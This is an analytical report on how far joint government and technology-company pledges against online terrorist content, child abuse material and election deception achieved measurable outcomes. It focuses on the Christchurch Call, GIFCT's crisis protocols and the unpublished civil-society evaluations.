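# What joint government and company pledges on online harms achieved, judged by outcomes

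## What are these pledges, and what would count as success?

Since the mid-2010s, governments and technology companies have made voluntary pledges to reduce online harm from terrorist material, the sexual abuse of children, hate speech and attempts to deceive voters. An early example came from the EU Internet Forum, which the European Commission announced in 2014 and where EU governments met Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and the question-and-answer site Ask.fm (Gorwa 2019, *The platform governance triangle*). Almost two years of meetings led to a code of conduct on hate speech. EU documents recommended voluntary commitments partly because they allowed a faster response than legislation.

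A hybrid pledge is a non-binding commitment on online harms that governments and companies make together, or that companies make at a government's prompting. Its signatories are the governments and companies that sign, endorse or join it. The definition includes both kinds of commitment because the best-known pledges differ considerably in who promises what.

### Who promises what

The Christchurch Call is a clear example of a joint pledge. On 15 March 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and streamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call*, the leaders of New Zealand and France led governments and companies in adopting voluntary commitments against terrorist and violent extremist content online. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Christchurch Call to eliminate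 terrorist & violent extremist content online* (2019) lists 17 governments, the European Commission and eight companies at the launch. Governments made one set of commitments, companies made another, and the two groups made a third together.

In 2020 five governments (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) consulted companies and then wrote the eleven principles in the US Department of Justice's *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*. The principles describe what companies should do, without committing the governments to anything. Companies that endorse them decide which ones fit their own risks. This is a hybrid pledge under the second half of the definition.

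The 2024 accord on AI and elections is harder to classify. Baker McKenzie's *Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* names 20 companies that announced it at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political leaders and security officials. The conference, which calls itself the convener, now lists 27 signatories. Neither the conference nor any signatory is a government. In the accord's text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the companies acknowledge that protecting elections "will require government leadership", but they give no government a task. The accord meets the definition only if political pressure in an election year counts as prompting, which is a stretch. It still belongs in the comparison as a borderline case because it has the same form as the other pledges and covers a harm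 that governments had taken up.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, is strictly an organisation rather than a pledge. GIFCT's *Governance* describes a board of company representatives; officials from six governments, the EU and the UN sit only on an advisory committee, where civil society has the majority. Governments did play a part in GIFCT's creation, however. Gorwa treats it as an industry initiative that arose from government pressure, and GIFCT's *About Our Leadership* traces its work back to the EU Internet Forum. Companies that signed the Christchurch Call later promised to invest in it. GIFCT is best understood as a means for companies to carry out pledges, but it also requires some commitments of its own. To join, a company must, among other things, publicly ban terrorist activity and publish regular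 transparency reports. Lantern, which Meta (2025) helped to establish, plays a similar role in child safety by letting participating companies share signals about predatory accounts.

Gorwa places arrangements like these on a "governance triangle", which Abbott and Snidal devised in 2009 for the regulation of corporations in general. Its corners are states, firms and NGOs, with NGOs defined broadly to include campaigners and academic researchers. The more influence a group has over a scheme, the closer the scheme is to that group's corner, though Abbott and Snidal meant the positions to be approximate. Gorwa puts the Christchurch Call and the EU's codes on hate speech and disinformation between states and firms, and GIFCT in the firms' corner. The other two cases, the child protection principles and the AI accord, came after Gorwa's article. By the same reasoning, the principles belong between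 states and firms, close to the states' corner because states drafted them, and the accord belongs in the firms' corner.

None of these pledges is near the NGO corner of Abbott and Snidal's scheme. Gorwa found that most of the EU negotiations had excluded civil society, most clearly the talks before the hate speech code. This exclusion affects the evidence as well as the fairness of the process, because in the scheme NGOs contribute independence, while firms contribute expertise and the ability to change their own conduct. A pledge between states and firms therefore has parties able to carry it out, but may have nobody independent to check whether they do.

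Gorwa cautions that the EU's "voluntary" codes often rest on a threat of legislation, so a company that signs one may not have felt free to refuse. The companies still expected to gain something, even if it was only a say in the rules.

| Pledge or body | Year | Parties | Core promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Internet Forum | 2014 (announced) | European Commission, EU governments, five companies | Discuss how platforms should combat terrorist content and hate speech |
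| EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech | 2016 | European Commission; Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube; eight later joiners | Promptly remove illegal hate speech |
| GIFCT | 2017 | Four founding companies; 39 members at the end of 2025 | Share hashes and coordinate responses to attacks |
| EU code of practice on disinformation | 2018 | Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla, three advertising associations; the Commission oversees | Disclose political advertising, act against false accounts, open data to researchers |
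| Christchurch Call | 2019 | 17 governments, European Commission, eight companies at launch | Eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online |
| Child protection Voluntary Principles | 2020 | Five governments as authors; companies endorse | Seek to prevent, find and report child sexual abuse material and grooming |
| Lantern | 2023 | Technology companies | Share signals about predatory accounts |
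| AI elections accord | 2024 | 20 companies at launch, 27 now | Seek to detect and address deceptive AI election content through 2024 |

### The material, and how companies recognise it

Terrorist and violent extremist content is material that promotes or shows terrorist or extremist violence, including attackers' own footage. Companies define it differently. Meta (2025) bans anything that glorifies or supports an attack it has designated, anything the perpetrator made, and bystanders' images of the moment visible victims are attacked. GIFCT at first covered images and videos from organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, then added attackers' own recordings in 2019, and later manifestos and links. Two companies that host the same files can therefore report different totals.

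Child sexual abuse material means images or video of the sexual abuse of children, including AI-generated images where the law covers them. The five governments' principles distinguish known material, which somebody has already identified and catalogued, from new material. New material is more urgent because the child in it may still be under the abuser's control. It is also much harder to find.

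Companies recognise known files by their hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints that software computes from an image or video. Nobody can rebuild a file from its hash, so companies can share hashes without sharing the material. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also finds similar-looking files, such as slightly edited copies. GIFCT's shared database held about 2.4 million hashes in 2025, and each member decides what to do about a match. For child abuse imagery, the main US list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whose analysts check a file at least three times before adding it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 12.1 million hashes shared with 78 companies. Companies can't use either list to detect material that nobody has seen before.

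### Output, behaviour and harm

Evaluators of aid projects distinguish what a project produces from what changes as a result. In the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions*, an output is a product or service, while an outcome is usually a change in how people or organisations behave. Online pledges also need a third level, which is harm to the people they are supposed to protect. For these pledges, outputs are the bodies and documents that signatories create, behaviour is what companies do differently, and harm is what users suffer or see.

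A hypothetical video site signs a pledge to stop attack footage from spreading. Over the next year it publishes a rule against such footage, joins a hash database and puts staff on call at night. These are outputs, and they might not get any video removed sooner. After the next attack, the site blocks copies of the footage within 20 minutes on average, down from six hours after the previous one, so its behaviour has changed. Users play the footage 200,000 times on the site, compared with 500,000 plays of the earlier attack's footage. Harm has also fallen, provided that people did not watch it elsewhere instead.

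Follow-through, meaning whether a signatory did the specific things it promised, can fall at any of these levels, depending on the pledge's wording. If the site had promised only to join the database, it kept its word on the day it joined. Real pledges are often softly worded. Ten of the eleven child protection principles begin "Companies seek to", and signatories of the AI accord committed to "working toward" machine-readable labels "as appropriate". A company can honour such pledges and change very little. Researchers studying environmental treaties found the same problem decades ago. *Intergovernmental Institutions*, by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, explains that states readily fulfil obligations that demand little adjustment, so high compliance doesn't necessarily mean that a treaty has had much effect.

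### Why outcomes are hard to judge

Suppose the invented site had ordered better matching software before it signed, and the software alone would have cut plays from 500,000 to 300,000. That 300,000 is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the pledge. The pledge then accounts for 100,000 fewer plays, a third of the apparent improvement. Mitchell and colleagues describe a scale, the Oslo-Potsdam solution, that runs from the counterfactual to the best result the members could have achieved together. If the best achievable figure was 50,000 plays, the pledge prevented 100,000 of a possible 250,000 plays, which puts it 40% of the way along the scale.

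For a real pledge, nobody can look up the 300,000, because there is no control group of companies randomly assigned not to sign. Companies that sign also tend to be already moving in the promised direction, and they help write promises that suit them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that analysts who ignore this will systematically overstate what an agreement achieved. They recommend looking at the laggards, since leaders would probably have improved anyway. When a reluctant member changes course and no other explanation fits, the agreement is more likely to be the cause.

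The problem is worst at the level of harm. ECG's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, a guide for evaluators at development banks, points out that outside influences matter more the further a result is from the outputs. Close to the outputs, a simple before-and-after comparison may be enough. If a hash database did not exist in 2015 and does now, few people will need a sophisticated counterfactual. But the number of people who watch a massacre also depends on many other things, including how the attacker publicised it and what the news showed.

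Attacks of this kind are also rare. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) records 14 activations of its incident response procedure during the year, across seven countries. With so few events, one unusually popular video can hide an improvement, and a year with few attacks can be mistaken for success.

Child sexual abuse is even harder to measure because it is hidden. US companies must report it to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that the totals measure only the level of reporting. They are not a proxy for the number of children abused, or a full indicator of how much abuse occurs on a given platform. Totals can change for reasons unrelated to the amount of abuse. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in 2025 and reports of child sex trafficking by 323%, after a 2024 US law required companies to report both. Of the 1.5 million reports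 that involved generative AI, Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million after it detected suspected abuse images in AI training data. Total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, which NCMEC attributed partly to a new way of bundling reports about the same viral content, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug. A child safety pledge that works can raise the count because companies look harder for abuse, and the count can fall because they stop looking.

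Much of the remaining data comes from the companies themselves. Meta removed over 19 million pieces of terrorism content from Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2024, but that count is nearly useless for judging harm because it leaves out how much stayed up and how many people saw it. A better measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to banned material. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples views rather than posts, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. However, Kieran Maynard's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, an independent compilation of Meta's figures, shows prevalence for only five of about 16 policy areas.

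Measured prevalence can also change when nothing on the platform has. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta attributed rises in measured prevalence largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Prevalence can also be low when the company removes little of the harmful content. Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* cites leaked documents in which Facebook's own researchers estimated that the company acted on 3 to 5% of hate speech. Facebook responded by citing prevalence. Both figures could be right, since hateful posts may receive a small share of views while nearly all of them stay up. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside auditor's favourable opinion on the figures for one quarter of 2021. That opinion does not settle which figure matters, because the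 auditor tested Meta's figures against set criteria, and a company can count correctly by criteria that miss most of the harm.

Legislation also makes a pledge's effect hard to isolate, because governments often pass laws while the pledge is still running. The EU's hate speech code dates from 2016. In 2017 Germany passed the NetzDG, which made large social networks liable if they failed to remove illegal content quickly. If Facebook removed more hate speech in Germany in 2018, the code, the statute or both may have caused it. According to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, the Commission brought a revised code into the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, in January 2025. That makes the effects of the code and the law even harder to separate. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in European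 air pollution, where a convention and EU directives covered the same emissions.

### What evidence would count

Checking outputs requires only public records, such as a membership list, a published policy or a working database. The one difficulty is that signatories sometimes list things they had already built or planned before they signed.

Evidence about behaviour should come from someone other than the company. Outsiders can test a platform directly, as the Commission's partner organisations do when they use a common method to check how companies carry out the hate speech code. NCMEC tracks what happens after it notifies a company about an image, and in 2025 removal took 2.6 days on average. Regulators in some countries can also legally require companies to answer questions about their practices (compelled disclosure). To credit the pledge with a change, one would want the change to follow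 the signature, to be absent at similar companies that did not sign, and to have left some evidence of its motive in documents or testimony. The change need not occur at every signatory. Mitchell and colleagues note that statistical studies of treaties, which estimate an average effect across all members, tend to find less effect than case studies, which examine particular members. A pledge that changed the behaviour of only one reluctant company would have achieved something, even if the average hardly shifted.

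Showing that a pledge reduced harm requires evidence of what people saw or suffered, including on services outside the pledge. For attack footage, that means counting copies and views across many services and comparing similar attacks. Child sexual abuse is a hidden crime, so nobody can draw a fair sample of the material. Researchers can usually show only a change in behaviour, such as faster removal of known images, and argue that this reduces harm. The argument is good for known images, because victims suffer again each time someone views the record of their abuse, but it is weaker for abuse that nobody has yet discovered.

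## Did governments and companies keep the promises of the Christchurch Call?

The Christchurch Call's 25 commitments can be assessed by who made them. Governments made five, companies made seven, and both made 13 together. New Zealand and France settled the wording in talks with the large platforms. They consulted civil society groups only afterwards and allowed no changes, as Badiei recalls in *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community* (2024).

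The Call grew quickly at first. Within two years it went from 17 governments to 55 and from eight companies to ten, according to *Case Study*, a page from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI and the platforms Discord and Vimeo joined in November 2023, Witton reported in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* (2023). In January 2025 the Call's chief executive, Paul Ash, put the membership at 56 countries and 19 companies in The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg's big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025). Badiei had quoted the same numbers six months earlier.

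### Which promises can anyone check?

The commitments vary a lot in how much an outsider could find out about them. The table gives examples from the Christchurch Call text.

| Commitment | Made by | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the consequences of sharing terrorist content | Companies | Yes, by reading the rules |
| Report regularly on the content they detect and remove | Companies | Yes |
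| Invest in and expand GIFCT | Companies | Yes |
| Develop a way to respond together after an attack | Both | Yes as to whether it exists, less easily as to whether it works |
| Limit the risk from livestreaming | Companies | Partly: new restrictions are visible, but the text has no test of "effective" |
| Respect human rights | Both | Partly: outsiders can document abuses, but the text does not define terrorist content |
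| Review algorithms that may lead users to such content | Companies | Only if companies open their data |
| Counter the drivers of terrorism, for example by fighting inequality | Governments | No: there is no measure and no end point |
| "Consider appropriate action" against misuse of online services | Governments | No: any government can say that it considered |

The signatories fulfilled a few commitments just by signing the Call. In these, they "affirm our willingness to continue to work together" and acknowledge that they may wish to do more about other harmful content.

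Companies made most of the promises that can be checked. Governments mainly promised to encourage, support and consider measures. Their firmest promise was to enforce existing laws against terrorist content, which was presumably already their responsibility.

### What the companies did

The clearest success is the reform of GIFCT, one of the few changes that can be traced to the Call. According to EFF, a digital rights group that took part, the reforms were announced at a Call meeting at the United Nations in September 2019, four months after the launch. GIFCT was to become an independent organisation, which went beyond the companies' pledge to invest in it and expand it. MFAT describes the Call as "the driving impetus" for this reform. New Zealand is not a neutral source, but the timing and setting support the claim.

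The reform made GIFCT a separate organisation, but its independence from its member companies is limited. The Spinoff reported at the time that technology companies would keep funding it, and their representatives still make up its board.

It is also only an output. *Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), a paper for New Zealand's cabinet from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives some evidence about behaviour. In a passage that appears to be about GIFCT, it credits the organisation with a system for quickly identifying attack videos and photos, and with a mentoring programme that raised performance across the industry. The passage has no figures. Officials also withheld parts of the same paragraph, citing the need to protect frank advice and negotiations, so the public version may be more favourable than the original.

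There is little evidence on whether companies kept their livestreaming promises. They pledged "immediate, effective measures", including identifying streams for real-time review. Ash told The Spinoff that there had been "many, many attempts" to stream attacks since Christchurch, and that most had been dealt with successfully. This is the chief executive's own assessment, and it doesn't show which companies changed their livestreaming rules or whether they did so because of the Call.

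The data on public reporting are much better, because the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has repeatedly counted how many of the 50 most popular content-sharing services publish reports specifically on terrorist and violent extremist content. In 2020, *Current approaches to terrorist and violent extremist content* found five. A year later, the second edition, *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online*, found 11. *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online 2022* found 15, and the fourth edition found 17 for 2023.

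The number of services publishing such a report more than tripled in three years, but 33 of the 50 still published none, and the yearly gain shrank from six to four to two. The counts cover the whole industry rather than the Call's signatories. They can't show that a company started reporting because it had signed, and new online safety laws in several countries may explain some of the increase. The OECD may have an interest in how the Call is judged, since it joined in May 2021, according to Scoop's *OECD Joins Christchurch Call To Action*, although its counts are not especially flattering to the Call.

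Merely publishing a report also falls short of the companies' promise to report "in a way that is measurable and supported by clear methodology". The five services that reported in 2020 used different definitions, estimation methods and timetables, and the OECD concluded that nobody could get a clear picture across the industry. By 2021 those five had added information, but services still used different metrics and definitions and reported at different intervals.

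The OECD's other list, of the 50 services that people use most to spread terrorist and violent extremist content, is more worrying. Eight services on this list published reports in 2022 and six in 2023. In the 2022 edition, 13 had no ban on the material and 17 provided no information. Only ten services on the list were also among the 50 most popular in 2023, which the OECD took as a sign that extremists were moving to smaller services as the large ones tightened their moderation. If so, the companies that signed the Call could keep every promise about reporting while much of the problem moved to other services.

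### The promise about algorithms

Companies also promised to review algorithms that might drive users towards terrorist content or amplify it, and to make changes where they found this happening. The Call lets them protect trade secrets in the process. This commitment matters because recommendations may influence people long before an attack, when there is no footage to remove.

Progress was slow. Two years after the launch, signatories said in a joint statement that they would look for ways to understand "algorithmic outcomes" better, according to Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call marks two years*. A $1.5 million research project with OpenMined, which builds software for studying private data without exposing it, followed in September 2022. The Spinoff's *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement* reported that Meta, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance were not listed as collaborators.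 RNZ's *Christchurch Call pushes against the algorithms* (2022) asked whether the work could undercut extremism without input from the biggest platforms, which was a fair question because the original worries were about Facebook and YouTube.

By mid-2023 New Zealand's officials could not say what had been achieved. The DPMC paper credits companies with "substantial efforts" to improve their recommendation systems, but adds that the effects are difficult to understand without independent study. Researchers needed sensitive data and faced legal, ethical and practical barriers to getting it. DPMC hoped the OpenMined project would help over time. The EU's Digital Services Act might also help, because it gives researchers a legal route to platform data.

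Meta and Google also stayed away from the leaders' summit in November 2023, and Witton reports that French president Emmanuel Macron criticised them for it. Their absence didn't break any of the 25 commitments, but it suggests that two of the most important signatories expected few consequences for missing the summit.

### What the governments did

There is less evidence about whether governments kept their own promises, and some of it comes from governments themselves. In an account of its contributions for 2022–23, for instance, the Government of Canada mentions funding for a non-profit and credits New Zealand's former prime minister Jacinda Ardern with making the Call "so successful". Such accounts can confirm outputs, but governments are unlikely to use them to record promises they broke.

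Most of the complaints against governments are about human rights, which all signatories undertook to respect. The complaints began at the launch in May 2019, when Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that the meaning of "terrorist and violent extremist content" varies between countries and that some can use the term arbitrarily. It gave the example of Jordan, a signatory, which had prosecuted journalists under terrorism laws for reporting critical of the government. Those prosecutions came before the Call and so broke no promise under it, but they illustrate a difficulty with the governments' promise to enforce their laws on terrorist content in a manner consistent with freedom of expression. A government that prosecutes a critic can say it is enforcing those laws, while the critic can say the prosecution violates freedom of expression.

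APC, an international network of civil society groups, objected that some of the Call's supporting governments actively or tacitly backed the spread of violent extremist content. It still joined the Call's advisory network, which New Zealand and France had set up in 2019 to make up for leaving civil society out of the negotiations. Access Now reported that in November 2020 members of the advisory network urged EU governments to honour the Call in their upcoming rules on terrorist content. In October 2024 the Christchurch Call Advisory Network (2024) objected that governments, technology companies and others had acted inconsistently with the Call during the war in Gaza.

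These accusations come from groups with a stake in the issue and don't prove that any government broke its promises. But the Call's text creates no body to hear complaints and sets no consequences for signatories that ignore them.

### The evaluations that stayed unpublished

New Zealand and France first tried to assess the Call a year and a half after its launch, by asking signatories what measures they had taken and whether they thought it was working. The *Christchurch Call community consultation* aimed to give a snapshot of progress and identify areas that needed more work. A consultation like this can show what signatories say they have done, but it doesn't verify their answers.

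In May 2022 the Call's advisory network began a pilot evaluation of ten signatories, on its own initiative and with its own resources. Members used surveys and desk research to assess six governments (Australia, Canada, France, India, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) and four companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Twitter). Four months later the network's co-chairs, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, gave some early results in *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*. They wrote that signatories needed to connect their policies more closely to the Call, show clearer evidence of checking their effects on human rights, and engage more meaningfully with civil society.

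The main account of what happened next comes from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that resigned from the network over it on 9 November 2023 and published its reasons. By its account, the finished reports met "significant pushback" when the network sent them to governments, and the objections came from more senior people than those who had taken part in the evaluation. The network was then strongly discouraged from publishing. It heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it in future, and that relations with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members voted to "bury" the reports.

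The Project blamed civil society as well as governments, complaining that too many groups withheld criticism to keep their access to policymakers. It respected the good faith of New Zealand and France, but concluded that the process provided "only the appearance of accountability".

Crump (2024), *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports*, published the following April, gives the secretariat's side by quoting DPMC's answer to a request under New Zealand's freedom of information law. DPMC confirmed that the secretariat had received or been copied into objections, and that it had raised concerns that publication could undermine trust among the Call's members. DPMC refused to release the objections because that could harm New Zealand's international relations. But it gave a different account of the vote, in which a majority of the network decided to publish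 "a fuller summary of key findings and recommendations" after consulting the secretariat and some of the governments under evaluation.

The two accounts can probably both be true. Both include the objections, the secretariat's discouragement and a majority vote, and the network could have shelved its detailed reports and published a summary instead. The timing is harder to explain, because DPMC says the drafts were shared in November 2023. The objections, the vote and the resignation would then all have happened within nine days, just before a leaders' summit.

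The executive summary of the Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Christchurch Call evaluation report November 2023* (2023) describes the Call as "an influential global convening body". But in the key finding that Crump quotes, the network found it "much harder to find evidence" that supporters had implemented their commitments than that they had declared their intent. Supporters rarely identified relevant work as a response to the Call, which made the Call's effect difficult to measure.

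That finding could mean that signatories did little, or that they did a good deal without mentioning the Call. Detailed reports on ten named signatories could have helped to establish which is true, but they were withheld. Hanne, in *Full of Sound and Fury*, names India and Canada among the governments that fell short, but this is a hostile, second-hand account of a radio interview with the Internet Governance Project's founder, Milton Mueller, and a poor substitute for the reports.

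The network was also in a weak position to resist. According to the DPMC paper, its members were volunteers, and New Zealand and France supported its part-time administrator. Those two governments also ran the secretariat and were among the ten signatories under evaluation. Such an arrangement can produce cautious reports even if everyone acts in good faith. The November 2023 summit endorsed work on a new evaluation process that would involve governments and companies as well as civil society. Signatories may cooperate more with that process, but it would also give them a say in how they are judged.

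### Who pays for the Call now

New Zealand stopped funding the Call on 1 July 2024, and its work passed to a charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, with Ardern as patron. The Call now relies on charities and on technology companies such as Meta and Microsoft, according to Wolbers (2024), *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*. The Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists income of NZ$3,722,406 and spending of NZ$2,253,742 for the year to March 2025. These totals do not separate company money from philanthropy. The Carnegie Corporation, a philanthropic donor, made a one-year grant in December 2024 to support the launch and a two-year grant in March 2026.

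Wolbers welcomed the change, arguing that New Zealand's taxpayers should not be the only ones with a stake in a global project and that a company that pays for the Call may take it more seriously than one that merely signed it. Wolbers also acknowledged that the sums are "pennies" to such companies. The same article compares the Call with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions and where Wolbers used to work. Meta has given the board more than $280 million and has implemented 71% of its recommendations. This suggests that funding a watchdog doesn't oblige a company to obey it, but the Call lacks even a compliance rate that people can argue about.

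Badiei, a former co-chair of the advisory network, was more concerned with control of the foundation. Badiei argued that civil society needed a clear role in its governing rules, and that the Call's wider community needed a say in choosing the board. Badiei's model was ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, whose bylaws define what each group may do. Badiei warned that without such rules others can easily set civil society's views aside, and the episode with the evaluations gave grounds for that worry.

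### The case for the Call

The most direct challenge to the Call's record is Howell (2024), *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Howell saw plenty of evidence of meetings but thought the platforms themselves had made the real gains in moderation. For example, Google built a tool for smaller platforms that the Call had promoted, and Howell considered it highly likely that the tool would have appeared anyway. That is plausible, but Howell offers no evidence about why Google built it, and Google had signed a promise to support smaller platforms. Howell's other main example is weaker because it concerns footage of a protester's self-immolation that remained online, which is shocking but not clearly terrorist or violent extremist content.

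Ash defends the Call by saying that it keeps companies engaged even when their politics change. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. Ash told The Spinoff that Meta had not changed its policy on dangerous organisations, the one that mattered for the Call, but conceded that more toxic discussion on Meta's services might encourage extremists to test the new limits. Ash was probably right that Meta had not abandoned a commitment. But a company can keep a policy without enforcing it, and the evidence Ash gave was Meta's own statement that it would carry on as before.

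After Elon Musk bought X, then called Twitter, in 2022 and cut its moderation staff, Ash said there was "a little bit of increased presence" of the Christchurch attack video on the platform. NE Global's *Countering online extremism online* reports that researchers at the Counter Extremism Project found clips of it there in April 2023. When the Call's staff contacted X about the video, they found the company responsive. That working relationship is useful, particularly with a company that was cutting back elsewhere. Still, X had promised measures to prevent uploads and to remove such material immediately and permanently. Taking the video down only after others had found it fell well short of that promise, especially since this video had prompted the pledge.

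By October 2026, Ash was arguing mainly for the value of the forum. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) wrote that many institutions behind online safety work were under strain, attention and money had moved to AI, and governments, companies and civil society had fewer places to work through disagreements. The main achievement Ash cited was the Call's protocol for responding to attacks, and a benchmark for testing how AI systems handle harmful conversations was due within weeks. Both are outputs rather than outcomes, but the protocol is the better test of the Call because later attackers also filmed themselves and people have counted how far the footage spread.

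## Do the crisis protocols stop footage of attacks from spreading?

A crisis protocol is an agreed procedure for companies and governments to alert one another and share hashes after an attack. The protocols have not stopped footage of the best-known attacks from spreading. They have probably made copies easier to catch on participating platforms, but the published figures don't show how much difference this makes.

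### What happens after an attack

GIFCT runs the protocol that companies use most directly. The protocol grew out of how its members responded in the days after the Christchurch attacks, according to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*.

When news of an attack breaks, GIFCT and its members first share what they know and look for signs that the attacker has posted or streamed anything. In 2025 they shared information about 113 violent incidents, 14 of which led to an activation, the formal start of a joint response.

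GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* sets out the four conditions that had to be met for the highest level of activation until 2025. A terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event had to have taken place. The attacker or an accomplice had to have streamed or recorded it, and the video had to show murder or attempted murder. The video also had to be circulating on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it was bound to reach them, so the protocol could start only once the footage was spreading or about to spread.

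GIFCT's Operating Board then makes a formal decision. If the board agrees, GIFCT alerts every member, and members can add hashes of the attacker's footage to the shared database so that others can look for matches. GIFCT also informs its advisory committee and the government of the affected country. It alerted the Russian government after a stabbing near Moscow in December 2025, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2025).

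GIFCT closes an activation when enough time has passed and members report that attempts to upload new versions have subsided. Members can still add hashes afterwards, and GIFCT holds a debrief with governments and civil society groups. Because members report only what they see on their own services, an activation can end while the footage is still easy to find elsewhere.

### How the Call's and the EU's protocols fit in

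*The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a study by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, describes the Christchurch Call's protocol as the first to set out across sectors what counts as a crisis, who should act and how they should communicate. It adds that GIFCT and others designed their protocols to work alongside the Call's. The EU Internet Forum agreed a third protocol, which any member state or Europol, the EU's police agency, can activate. By October 2022 they had used it once, when material about the murder of the French teacher Samuel Paty was circulating.

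The three protocols are connected mainly through shared contacts and rehearsals. In September 2019, companies, European police and governments from outside the EU met at Europol's headquarters and worked through a six-part scenario to see how GIFCT's protocol and the EU's would apply. A second exercise followed in Wellington that December. After the Buffalo attack in 2022, the Call's staff in New Zealand held their own debrief for governments, companies and civil society. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) also lists national protocols for Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

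Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed group, alerts platforms to terrorist material and can reach platforms that don't belong to GIFCT. It normally flags only material from groups, people or attacks that democratic states or international bodies have designated as terrorist. When any of the three international protocols starts, it also flags the attacker's footage, even without a designation.

### The 2025 revision and the activation record

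GIFCT replaced its framework in September 2025. The old one had three levels, ranked by severity. The highest was for video of killing, the next for other material from the attacker, such as photos or text, and the lowest for events with a strong online element but no confirmed footage of violence. GIFCT (2025) announced three new types, which it does not rank:

- A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material that the attacker made, and is the only type that lets members add hashes for the attack.
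- A Digital Footprint Incident covers an attacker who was very active online but produced no media as part of the attack.
- An Incident Advisory covers events that are unusually confusing or have no clear end.

The consultation behind the revision had raised GIFCT's concerns about AI-generated content after attacks and about attackers who radicalise without joining a group.

GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists 62 activations from the Christchurch attack to the end of October 2026, with 35 before 2026 and 27 in 2026. Activations that allowed hash sharing also became more frequent, with 13 before 2026 and ten in 2026.

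These numbers don't measure success. They could rise because there are more attacks, the criteria are broader, or GIFCT hears about attacks sooner. An activation shows that companies received an alert, but not what they did with it. The GIFCT handbook recommends tracking how long companies take to act on content or accounts, which would be much more useful. GIFCT's public notices on individual attacks give the time of activation and the number of hashed items, but not how quickly companies responded.

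Hash counts are not much better as a measure. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) gives about six "visually distinct" items for an attack in Montreal and about 6,681 for the stabbing near Moscow. A distinct item is a cluster of hashes for images or videos that look the same to a person, so there can't be more items than hashes. But GIFCT's annual report lists only 6,652 hashes under the Moscow label. Members may have deleted some hashes in the two weeks between the counts, but the 6,681 figure is more likely a mistaken count of individual hashes. Even a correct count would mostly show how many versions members had found and recorded. The largest label in the database, with 119,764 hashes, is for the killing of one man in Udaipur, India, while Christchurch has 90,772.

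### Six attacks compared

No crisis protocol was in place when the Christchurch attack was streamed on Facebook. According to the company's own account, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the stream had fewer than 200 views while it was live and about 4,000 by the time the company removed it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the stream ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the message board 8chan had already linked to a copy on a file-sharing site.

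Facebook then removed about 1.5 million copies in 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. The other 300,000 or so got onto the site before Facebook removed them. Just Security's *Sizing Up Facebook's New Disclosures About the Christchurch Shooting* quotes Facebook giving the same figure. Ofcom wrongly describes the 1.2 million as "further" copies, which would bring the total to 2.7 million.

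Seven months later, an attacker in Halle, Germany, streamed his attack for 35 minutes on Twitch, Amazon's live video service. Five people watched live, The Washington Times (2019) reported, but Twitch automatically saved a recording that about 2,200 people viewed in the half hour before Twitch removed it. Twitch shared a hash of the video through GIFCT, but the newspaper still found a copy within moments of searching the next day.

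| Attack | Live audience | Time to removal | Later spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 (Facebook) | Fewer than 200 views | At least 29 minutes after the stream began | About 1.5 million copies removed or blocked by Facebook in 24 hours |
| Halle, October 2019 (Twitch) | Five viewers | Recording up for 30 minutes after the stream | About 2,200 views of the recording; copies easy to find next day |
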